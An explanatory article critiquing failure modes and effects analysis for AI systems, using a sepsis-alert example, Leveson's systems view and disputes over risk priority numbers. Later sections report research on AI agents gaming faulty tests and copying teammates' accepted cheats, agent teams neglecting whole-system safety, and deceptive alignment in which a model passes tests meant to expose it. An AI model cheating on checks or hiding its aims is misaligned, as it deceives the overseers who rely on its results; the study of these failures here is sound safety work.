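# Critiques of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis for System-Level AI Failures

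## How failure modes and effects analysis works

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for identifying how a product or process could cause harm before it does. A team divides the system into parts or steps, lists the ways each one can fail, works out what each failure would lead to, and ranks the failures so that the most serious get attention first. Engineers use it on aircraft, cars, chemical plants and medical devices. In the 2020s, researchers and hospitals began using it on AI systems.

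Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, argues that a list of failures misses accidents in which every part meets its specification. Roel Dobbe has applied this argument to AI. Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts instead from the dangerous states of the whole system. Separately, critics do not accept the number that FMEA teams use for ranking as a valid measure of risk.

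### Origins

FMEA comes from reliability engineering, the study of how often and why equipment breaks down. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* traces it to the US military in the 1940s and dates the first written procedure to 1949. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, points out that some authors credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gave engineers on the Apollo programme a way to find the hardware items that contributed most to unreliability and to danger for the crew. Car makers adopted the method in the late 1960s, according to SAE, the engineering society that publishes many of the industry's standards. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors released a joint manual in 1993, and Carlson, McCullen and Miller (1995), in *Why SAE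 J1739?*, describe how the three companies revised it into a common reference for designs and manufacturing processes.

The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a revision of the 1949 document, sets out the classic form in detail. The department limited it to equipment, writing that it "does not apply to software". Later practitioners dropped that limit. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied software FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system. They note that software components often behave incorrectly rather than fail in the traditional way.

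### A hospital example

In an invented example, a hospital installs a system to warn staff of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs and can kill within days or hours. A model uses vital signs and laboratory results to score every inpatient's risk. When a score passes a threshold, a pager alerts the nurse on duty, who examines the patient and calls a doctor if necessary. A dashboard at the nurses' station shows the current scores. A hospital committee sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases but sends more alerts.

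The invented example resembles real systems. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 review, treats three questions as central: who receives an alert, what threshold triggers it and whether staff can manage the number of alerts. It found that studies of sepsis prediction systems address these questions inconsistently.

### The procedure

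The team starts by setting the boundary of the system and dividing the system into parts or steps. For each one, it writes down the function, which is what the part or step must deliver and within what limits. The Department of Defense asks teams to draw block diagrams of how the functions depend on one another and to define in advance what counts as a failure of each output. For the hospital's pager, a failure might be any alert that doesn't reach the nurse on duty within one minute.

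Analysts next identify the failure modes. A failure is a component or step not doing what its specification requires, and a failure mode is one particular way of failing. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) gives the example of a bearing that cracks or breaks. Under the 1980 standard, analysts derive failure modes from the system's stated requirements and ask whether each item could operate too early, fail to operate on time, work only intermittently, fail to stop when it should, lose its output, or deliver a degraded one. Timing errors, such as a page that arrives an hour late, and partial faults therefore count as failures along with outright breakdowns.

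For each failure mode, the team records the cause, the effect and any existing controls meant to prevent or detect it. An effect at one level of the system can cause further effects at higher levels. For example, if a laboratory value arrives late, the model computes too low a score, the pager stays silent and the patient's treatment starts late. The analyst normally treats each failure as the only one in the system, with some exceptions. Under the standard, the analyst must consider the effect of a second failure if the first would be undetectable, and the analysis of a backup must include the conditions that would call it into use. Sulaman and colleagues still count the restriction to single causes as a general limitation of the method.

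Then the team rates each row for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), usually from 1 to 10. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, use a scale that American medical physicists drew up for radiotherapy. On that scale, an occurrence of 1 means a failure in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and a 10 means more than 5%. Severity goes from "no effect" to "catastrophic". A high detection rating means that the fault is hard to detect. Mercolli and colleagues call this rating "lack of detectability", which is clearer. The scale is easy to get backwards. Sulaman and colleagues use five-point scales, and their detection scale, as printed, gives 1 for a very low chance that existing controls will catch the cause and 5 for a very high one. Taken literally, that would push well-hidden faults down the ranking.

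The product of the ratings is the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

With ten-point scales it runs from 1 to 1,000. Three rows for the sepsis system might look like this:

| Row | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model misses a case | A lab value arrives late | No alert; treatment starts late | Nurses' routine checks | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
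| B | Pager does not deliver | No signal in part of the ward | Nurse does not learn of the alert | Automatic report of undelivered pages | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| C | Dashboard shows an old score | Screen stops refreshing | Nurse judges the patient by outdated information | Small time stamp beside each score | 6 | 5 | 5 | 150 |

Rows A and B have a severity of 9 because a patient can die of untreated sepsis. Row B still gets a low total because the pager rarely fails and staff soon find out when it does. A failure listed under one part can start in another, as in row A, where the model's failure starts in the delivery of laboratory data.

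The team also has to account for what it does not know when it assigns ratings. Mercolli and colleagues applied the method to a clinic in which an AI model reads scans and a physician interprets the output. They scored a hardware failure at 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 and a faulty prediction from a model that is not robust at 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. They had no information about the model's robustness, so they assumed that it was unreliable and that its errors would go unnoticed.

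Finally, the team acts on the highest RPNs and rates the rows again. Suppose the hospital makes the dashboard turn grey whenever its data are more than ten minutes old. The fault is now easy to see, so row C's detection rating drops from 5 to 2 and its RPN falls from 150 to 60. Row A moves to the top of the list. The 1980 standard instead sorts failures into four categories by their worst potential consequence, from catastrophic to minor, and gives first priority to eliminating those in the top two. Under that rule, rows A and B, which can lead to a death, would have been at the top from the start.

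### Components, processes and systems

The failures an FMEA can find depend heavily on what the team chooses as its rows. In a component FMEA, the rows are parts, such as the model, pager and dashboard in the table above. In a process FMEA, they are the steps of a piece of work, including those that people carry out. A process FMEA of the same ward would have rows for the nurse reading the page, the nurse examining the patient and the doctor ordering antibiotics, and perhaps one for the committee reviewing the threshold. A system FMEA covers the functions of whole subsystems and the links between them. It could include the effects of the laboratory's computer and the model using different units for the same measurement.

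Sulaman and colleagues explain that an effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the level above. For example, the pager's manufacturer would treat a flat battery as the failure mode and a missed page as the effect, while the hospital would treat the missed page as the failure mode.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both wider forms of FMEA to text-to-image software. They wrote a process FMEA for six filtering steps in the preparation of training data and found 22 failure modes. In one, a filter for non-English text also removes English words that are new or particular to one social group. They also wrote a system FMEA for a finished product with three subsystems (a filter on the user's prompt, the image generator, and a filter on the resulting images) and found 14 failure modes.

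These distinctions matter because when a critic cites an accident that a component FMEA would have missed, a defender can often point to a row in a process FMEA that would have covered it.

### Use on AI systems

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) was an early proposal to bring FMEA to machine learning. It describes an internal audit, which a company's own staff carry out before launch. The FMEA starts in the stage where auditors map the system and decide which risks to test. One of the paper's hypothetical clients wants a tool to screen for child abuse. False positives overwhelm staff and may separate families, while false negatives may leave a child injured or dead. The paper's authors knew of no earlier use of FMEA to assess the ethical risks of AI in production.

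More recent proposals apply the method to subjects further from hardware. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a sample row whose "component" is an AI system's alignment mechanism, such as training on human feedback. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the cause is training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. The row lists the chance of detection as extremely low.

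Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose an "AI-FMEA" that also covers agents, meaning AI systems that act through software tools. They sort failures into technical components, the agent's operating loop, its conduct, and the network and governance around it. Their summary table lists twelve failure modes, from drifting input data to groups of agents that conform to one another or deadlock, with causes, warning signs and controls for each instead of numerical ratings. They also define failure more broadly than a hardware engineer would have in 1980, counting unauthorised actions, breaches of policy, and correct answers reached by invalid reasoning.

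Radiotherapy offers a case of actual use. The Radiation Planning Assistant, from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, automatically outlines tumours and organs on a scan and draws up a treatment plan for staff to check. Two earlier FMEAs of the tool had found 68 and then 290 failure modes. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had language models suggest more, and after discarding duplicates and irrelevant entries the team kept 79 new ones. Three exceeded 125, the RPN that the team treated as the mark of high risk, and all three concerned people:

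- Staff skip a quality check because they assume that the software or a colleague has done it (8 × 5 × 9 = 360).
- Staff silently leave responsibility to others (8 × 4 × 8 = 256).
- Nobody has the job of validating the outlines (6 × 4 × 8 = 192).

Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible but said their own division of duties made the risks less likely. The pattern is not limited to one tool. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*, a 2026 review of FMEAs in a related field, found that the most consistent weak points were where staff and computers interact, particularly under time pressure.

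So FMEA, at least in its process form, can cover people and organisations. But the last of the three entries fits the definition of failure poorly. If nobody has the job of checking the outlines, nobody is departing from a specified duty. The team found a gap in the specification itself, and finding it required people who knew the clinic and prompting from a language model.

### Failure, hazard and loss

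Safety engineers distinguish failures from losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned want to avoid, such as a death, an injury or the end of a mission. Losses need not be physical, and Rismani and colleagues included loss of creativity and loss of reputation. A hazard is a state of the whole system that, together with worst-case outside conditions, leads to a loss. In the hospital, the silent pager is a failure, and the hazard is a ward where a patient with signs of sepsis goes unexamined. The worst-case outside condition is a fast-moving infection, and the loss is the patient's death or lasting injury from sepsis.

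A failure can occur without creating a hazard, as when the pager breaks on a night when no patient is ill, and a hazard can pass without a loss if a doctor happens to look in. In an FMEA, the analyst starts with a failure in a part or a step, works upwards to any hazards it could cause, and records them in the effect column.

FMEA finds every hazard only if each one results from a departure from specified function, an assumption Leveson rejects. Its ranking also assumes that it makes sense to multiply severity, occurrence and detection, and practitioners have doubts about this. Quality Magazine reports that the newer FMEA handbook replaces the product with a matrix of action priorities. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on checks in radiotherapy, describes the occurrence and detection scales as "highly non-linear"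 but keeps the multiplication for consistency and convenience.

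## Accidents in which no component fails

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, builds her objection to FMEA on the definition of failure. A component that meets its requirements has not failed, even when the requirements themselves call for something dangerous. Her argument runs as follows:

1. An FMEA team looks for ways in which parts can depart from their specifications.
2. Some accidents happen while every part meets its specification.
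3. An FMEA team will therefore not find those accidents.

Most of the dispute is about how such accidents happen and whether a broader FMEA could catch them.

Leveson also draws a stronger conclusion, that techniques such as FMEA "are not appropriate for safety analysis". Her premises support a weaker one, because a method that misses one class of accident can still be good at finding another, and she accepts that broken parts still cause accidents. She is milder in the more recent *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), where she wants to extend the older assumptions about why accidents happen and keep what is true in them.

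### Reliability and safety

Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, crashed on Mars in 1999. Its software shut off the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this noise and did not regard it as a fault. But the software engineers had instructions to treat such a signal as a landing, so the software shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Leveson points out that the legs and the software both met their requirements. The requirements did not mention the noise or include a rule that would have made it harmless, such as ignoring the leg sensors until the craft was within forty metres of the ground.

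Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, which arises from how parts work together and can happen without any part failing. More reliable legs or software would not have saved the lander.

Engineers define reliability as the probability that something meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. They can measure it for a single valve on a test bench. Safety is the absence of accidents, and judging whether a valve is safe requires knowing what plant it is in and what happens when it opens. Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and analysts cannot determine it by examining each part separately.

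A system can also be safe with unreliable parts. On old railways, a weighted signal arm dropped to "stop" if its cable broke, so a broken cable delayed trains but did not cause collisions. Sometimes reliability and safety conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it does more damage when it bursts because the pressure inside is higher.

### Interactions, specifications and organisations

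The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows how a protective device can make things worse by working as designed. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with a liquid, ethylbenzene. The liquid reacted with the catalyst, which nobody expected, and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded. Leveson stresses that the protective equipment worked as designed. However, nobody had retested the catalyst as its composition changed over the years, and Shell did not properly follow its own procedures for managing change.

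Other accidents come from specification errors, in which a part causes harm even though it meets its requirements, because those requirements are wrong or incomplete. In a British chemical plant, a computer controlled one valve for catalyst and another for cooling water. Nobody told the software engineers that the water valve had to open first, and they apparently assumed that the order did not matter. Leveson writes that nearly all the serious software accidents of the preceding twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that threatened safety came mostly from gaps in the documented requirements and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the craft. The study covers two spacecraft with hand-programmed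 software, so it is weak evidence of how often trained AI models go wrong for the same reason.

A part's specification also includes little about the pressures on the people around it. Safety researchers use the term sociotechnical system for the technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build, use and oversee it. Leveson's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The ferry was on an unfamiliar route where the loading ramp did not reach the upper car deck at high tide, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The first officer was short of time and left the car deck before the ship cast off. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them. The people who planned the ship, the harbour and the timetable each made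 sensible decisions with the information they had, but none could see how those decisions would combine.

But at Zeebrugge, the crewman who was supposed to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. That is an ordinary failure, and a process FMEA could easily have included a row for "doors not closed before departure". Zeebrugge is better evidence that organisations shape accidents than that accidents happen without failures. Mars Polar Lander is a clearer example of the latter. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a version of the problem in which no one fails at their job. Employees can work very reliably toward a goal, such as a launch date, that conflicts with safety.

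### Too many alerts

In the sepsis example, suppose the hospital has 400 inpatients on a given day and 8 of them have sepsis. The specification requires the model to flag 75% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and to leave 85% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The model does exactly that:

- True alerts: 0.75 × 8 = 6
- False alerts: 0.15 × 392 = 58.8, or about 59

A nurse needs ten minutes to check each alert, so the day's alerts take about 11 nurse-hours. If the staff have five hours to spare, they can answer 30 alerts. They take them in no particular order because the pager does not show which patients have the highest scores. They therefore reach about 46% of the alerts and, on average, 2.8 of the 6 true ones. The system catches about 35% of the sepsis cases, although the model's sensitivity is 75%.

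No component has failed. The model meets its targets, the pager delivers every page within a minute, the dashboard is up to date, and the nurses check as many patients as their time allows. The specification sets no limit on the number of alerts.

When the committee hears about the missed cases, its natural response is to lower the threshold so that the model misses fewer patients. The share of cases that staff catch is

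sensitivity × (alerts answered ÷ alerts sent)

so a lower threshold can backfire. With invented but plausible figures for two other thresholds, the results look like this:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per day | Alerts answered | Share of cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 70% | 125 | 30 | 22% |
| Current | 75% | 85% | 65 | 30 | 35% |
| Higher | 60% | 95% | 24 | 24 | 60% |

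The ward catches more patients at the higher threshold, even though the model misses more. An engineer who tested only the model's sensitivity would rank the three settings in the wrong order.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative to the failure view is an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It attributes accidents to inadequate enforcement of safety constraints, which are limits the system must stay within. For Mars Polar Lander, the constraint was a limit on how hard the craft could hit the ground. A constraint might not hold because of a broken part, a missing requirement, a manager's decision, or a regulator who never checks.

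The model describes a system as layers of controllers, each giving commands to the layer below and getting feedback from it. A controller can be a person, a committee or software. To keep a process safe, a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a picture of its current state, which Leveson calls a process model. Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong. The lander's software registered a landing that had not happened, and the ferry's captain thought the doors were shut when they were open.

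In the hospital, the constraint is that staff must promptly examine any patient with signs of sepsis. The committee can act by changing the threshold, but it assumes that nurses answer every page, and nobody sends it a count of unanswered pages. An analyst who draws this loop has a reason to ask about the missing count even though every device on the ward works. STPA, the hazard analysis that Leveson built on STAMP, turns such questions into a procedure.

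### Dobbe's extension to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, four of which directly concern the analysis of components.

Dobbe uses software that predicts where crime will happen to illustrate the claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Developers can test the model for bias, but testing the model alone won't reveal a feedback loop in its training data. If the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and the arrest records may become training data for the next model.

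Another criticism is that describing an accident as a chain of events is too narrow. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road in Florida, and the car's driver died. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The system therefore did not depart from its design when it failed to identify the lorry.

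Dobbe also adopts Leveson's idea that operator error is a product of the environment in which people work. In the sepsis example, a hospital could write a rule that nurses must answer every page. Each unanswered page would then count as a failure, and an FMEA team could list it. But the nurses would need 11 hours to follow the rule and have only five, so retraining them would not help.

The remaining lesson is that highly reliable software is not necessarily safe, because its requirements may be wrong. Dobbe thinks this problem is especially serious for large language models, which have so many possible uses that developers struggle to set reasonable safety requirements.

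In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) uses these points to criticize the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the field by 96 experts. He argues that the experts mostly discuss ways to make a model's outputs more reliable and treat this as safety. His counterexample is aviation, where weather models are often wrong but pilots have live measurements and training to deal with sudden changes. He concludes that no AI model can be safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms.

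Safety does depend on context, but that last step overlooks properties of a model, such as a tendency to hide its mistakes, that would make it more dangerous in almost any context. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, offers a more modest account of emergence. On this account, safety is simple to describe at the level of the whole system and unnecessarily complicated to describe at the level of components. Describing a hazard part by part may therefore still be possible.

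### Evidence from teams of AI agents

Researchers can test these ideas with teams of AI agents, because they can run the same model alone and in a group. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe as a group. They describe six ways in which groups can fail even when one organisation controls every agent. For example, agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them, or agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input. The guide offers advice for risk managers and does not measure how often these failures occur.

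*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which AI agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested each finished program on 100 others, 28 of them with sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Treating only the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

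In some runs a single agent did all the work. In others, a project manager divided it among eight coders, with every agent running on the same model. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The teams' programs caught fewer cases:

| Model | Team's sensitivity compared with a single agent (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
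| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, when the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation. So neither a model's behaviour when working alone nor its behaviour in a team on a different task predicted how it would behave in a team.

The explanation fits Leveson's account well. Coders in teams tended to stay within their own module. They were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted statistically for these three behaviours, 84% of the gap on the sepsis task disappeared. Having agents review each module did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification for the whole system and give one coder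 the job of enforcing it, with permission to change any file.

These findings have several limitations. A language model classified the agents' behaviour with access to each run's final result, which could have biased the classifications, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The same explanation accounted for much less of the gap on the news task. All the models were from Anthropic.

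*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating with 20,111 agents. The agents were given programming problems with one faulty test that a correct program could not pass. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

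These agents broke an explicit rule, so they did fail, and an FMEA could have a row for that failure. But the row would give the wrong frequency if the team had estimated it by testing agents one at a time. Leveson identifies the faulty assumption that analysts make when they divide a system into parts, which is that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole. There was also a specification error. The automatic checker worked as designed, labelling a program "accepted" whenever it passed the visible tests, and agents often cited the label as their reason for copying the cheat.

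Vaid's results also count against the strongest version of the system view. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it was shown a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The other models were tested in the same setting, so the choice of component made a large difference.

### What an FMEA table can hold

Defenders of FMEA can reply that process and system FMEAs already go beyond parts to steps, functions and interfaces. Leveson herself writes that interfaces play a role in most accidents, so teams are right to list them. An FMEA might have caught the problem with Mars Polar Lander. Under the 1980 standard, analysts ask whether each item could operate too early, and asking this about the touchdown signal would have shown them that the engines could stop in mid-air.

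The broadest rows are of limited use because they restate the hazard. A team could write "the ward does not examine a patient with signs of sepsis in time" as the failure of a function, but it would still have to work down from there to the causes, and FMEA works up from failures to their effects.

An analyst can also write any known interaction as a row in an FMEA table. For the alert overload, the failure mode would be "more alerts than nurses can check", the cause "threshold set without regard to staffing", and the effect "late treatment". Pan and colleagues already list groups of agents that conform to one another as a failure mode, and Reid and colleagues call all six of their group problems failure modes. Leveson's claim would be false if it were that an FMEA table cannot hold such accidents.

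Leveson's criticism is much stronger as a claim about which hazards FMEA helps analysts discover than about which ones they can record. Analysts can easily record the alert overload once somebody has thought of it, but examining the model, the pager and the dashboard one at a time may not lead anyone to think of it. Leveson writes that attempts to extend the older methods to software have not succeeded in practice, but she supports this with an argument about the causes of accidents, not with trials of FMEA. No method supplies a fact that nobody on the team knows. At Moerdijk, for example, everyone believed that the liquid and the catalyst could not react.

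A team could instead try to check every combination of failures. Suppose a system has 20 parts with 4 failure modes each. A standard FMEA has 80 rows. If the team also considers every pair of failures in two different parts, it has 3,040 combinations to review, which would take about 250 hours at five minutes each. There are 72,960 combinations of failures in three different parts.

Even that list would leave out the alert overload, which involves no failures. To find it, the team would have to look at how parts interact when they work normally. The team could feasibly check all 190 pairs of parts. Leveson accepts that dividing a system up works well when analysts can examine its interactions in pairs, but the overload depends on at least three things together: the threshold, the number of patients without sepsis, and the hours that nurses have free.

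## Why the risk priority number is disputed

Teams use the risk priority number (RPN) to decide which failures to fix first. Critics argue that it can put failures in the wrong order even when a team has listed and rated every failure correctly. This objection is independent of Leveson's.

### Multiplying ranks

Severity, occurrence and detection are rated on ordinal scales, which rank items but don't show how far apart the ranks are. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives the example of a doctor who rates a patient's improvement from 1 to 5. A 4 is better than a 2, but it isn't necessarily twice as good, and the step from 1 to 3 may be larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 4. The product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings has a clear meaning only if the sizes of such steps are known.

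On the radiotherapy scale Mercolli and colleagues used, the frequency of failures rises more than 500-fold as the occurrence rating goes from 1 to 10.

This can change what a hospital fixes first. In the sepsis table, row C (the dashboard shows an old score) has an RPN of 150 and outranks row A (the model misses a case), which has 108. Only the order of the severity ratings carries meaning, so the team could replace them with any other numbers in the same order. Suppose it keeps severities 1 to 6 and doubles 7 to 10:

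- Row A goes from 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 to 18 × 3 × 4 = 216.
- Row C stays at 6 × 5 × 5 = 150.

Row A now ranks first, even though neither the ward nor anyone's judgement of it has changed. The original ranking therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of labels.

Row A ranks ahead of row B (the pager does not deliver) under any such relabelling because it scores at least as high on all three scales. But row A is more severe than row C, while row C is more frequent and harder to detect. To rank these two, the team must decide how much extra frequency makes up for lower severity. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (Bowles, 2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". According to Shebl and colleagues, Bowles argues that teams generally can't compare RPNs without some measure of cost that links a change on one scale to a change on another.

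### Gaps and ties

Three ten-point scales allow 1,000 combinations of ratings but only 120 different products, so 88% of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur. The four highest possible values are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800. Most combinations give low scores. The average across all 1,000 is about 166, so an RPN of 200 is above average even though it looks low on a scale that goes up to 1,000.

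The gaps do little harm by themselves, because a ranking uses only the order of the scores. They matter when managers treat a fall in the RPN as a measure of progress. Shebl and colleagues give an example of two failures that both have an RPN of 192. The first is rated 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection, and the second is rated 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first RPN but only 24 to the second.

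Ties are a more serious problem. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of ratings. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) questions whether severity, occurrence and detection ratings of 8, 1, 1 really describe the same risk as 2, 2, 2. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) gives a starker example of two failures that both score 120. Ratings of 10, 6, 2 describe a threat to life that existing checks are very likely to catch, while ratings of 2, 6, 10 describe a fault that customers would barely notice.

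### Severe but rare failures

In row 21 of their collision-avoidance FMEA, Sulaman and colleagues consider an attacker who poses as one of the system's measuring devices. On five-point scales, they rate this failure 5 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which gives an RPN of 15 out of a possible 125. This is the lowest score of the 21 rows, below a failed warning display at 18. Sulaman and colleagues use the row to show that the RPN can be misleading.

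The low rank is partly defensible. An occurrence rating of 1 stands for a probability of 0.01%. A failed switch from automatic to manual braking has the same severity and an RPN of 80, and Sulaman and colleagues put its probability at 10%. If both probabilities were right, an engineer minimising expected harm would care even less about the attacker than the RPN suggests. But Sulaman and colleagues based their occurrence ratings partly on each component's complexity, which is a poor guide to whether somebody will attack it. An attacker who finds a weakness can also exploit it repeatedly.

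### Whether teams agree

*Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) tested whether two teams would produce the same analysis. Fourteen staff from an English hospital trust formed two teams of seven, each with at least one senior doctor, one nurse and one pharmacist. Both teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams had the same facilitators, ground rules and ten-point scales, and each met four times for 90 minutes.

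The teams drew similar maps of the process, but their failures and scores differed widely:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures listed | 50 | 50 |
| Range of RPNs | 12–168 | 32–576 |
| Total RPN of the shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |
| RPN for giving the drug to the wrong patient | 12 | 168 |
| Failures with an RPN of 168 or more | 3 | 34 |

Only 17 failures appeared on both teams' lists, and the teams gave none of them the same RPN. No failure was in both teams' top five.

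The two teams also ranked the shared failures in a different order, which a difference in strictness alone would not explain. Team 1 scored the lack of a doctor to write the prescription at 96 and a nurse not hearing about a new prescription at 14. Team 2 scored the corresponding failures at 80 and 210.

The study covered only two teams and one topic, so it can't show how much teams usually differ. Some of the disagreement probably came from the teams' membership, since team 2 had four pharmacists and team 1 had two pharmacists and a laboratory manager. Knowing this doesn't help a hospital that runs a single FMEA, because it has no second list to compare with its own. *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, which describes a radiotherapy course, advises against directly comparing RPNs across treatment sites because separate groups scored them.

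Shebl and colleagues then compared the two analyses with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 9 were of types the teams had not listed, and 7 of those were omitted doses. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, but staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year.

The incident reports are good evidence that omitted doses happened and that the teams missed them, but they are weak evidence of how often failures occur. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records.

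### What AI adds

Occurrence ratings depend on experience of past failures. On a common scale that Franceschini and Galetto reproduce, a 1 means that failure is unlikely and that "history shows no failure". A new kind of AI failure has no history, so a team that reads the scale literally could rate it 1 without any evidence that it is unlikely.

Detection ratings assume that some test would reveal the fault. The same scale runs from proven methods available at the concept stage (1) to no known technique (10). If an update to the sepsis model made it score patients with kidney disease too low, the ward wouldn't notice, because a wrong low score looks just like a right one. The hospital would find the fault only by checking later which of these patients developed sepsis, and the FMEA team can't rate that check unless somebody has thought of it. Deceptive alignment is even harder to detect,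 because a deceptive model may pass the tests meant to expose it.

A team can assume the worst, as Mercolli and colleagues did when they rated detection at 10 for their model's robustness. A rating of 2 would have lowered that row's score from 240 to 48. Both scores would look equally precise in the finished table, although neither would be based on a measurement.

Some AI failures don't have these problems. The hospital can measure how often its model misses cases by running it on last year's records, as long as the patients and the laboratory's methods stay much the same.

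### Replies and replacements

Many practitioners reply that the RPN is only an aid to discussion. *Failure mode and effects analysis: views of hospital staff in the UK* reports interviews with 21 leaders of medicines teams, in which participants described FMEA as subjective but also as a structured way to bring professionals together. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) regards all RPNs as nonsense, but concedes in the comments below the article that an FMEA is better than nothing before production starts, when there are no data.

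Shebl and colleagues agree that discussing failures is useful but see no need to assign numbers to them. They warn that a team may work to reduce its RPNs instead of protecting patients. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an editorial in which the same three researchers say the scores give "an unwarranted impression of objectivity". The editorial puts the staff time for a typical hospital FMEA at 96 hours.

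The reply works if an organisation uses the scores only to prompt discussion, but not if it uses them to allocate money. With a cut-off of 168, the trust would have addressed 3 failures on team 1's list and 34 on team 2's.

Another remedy is to review severe failures separately, whatever their RPN. Franceschini and Galetto describe a policy of examining every failure with a severity above 9 or an RPN above 500. A similar rule would bring the attacker in row 21 to the team's attention. It would not rank the severe failures against each other, and there can be many. In the collision-avoidance FMEA, 15 of the 21 rows have one of the top two severity ratings.

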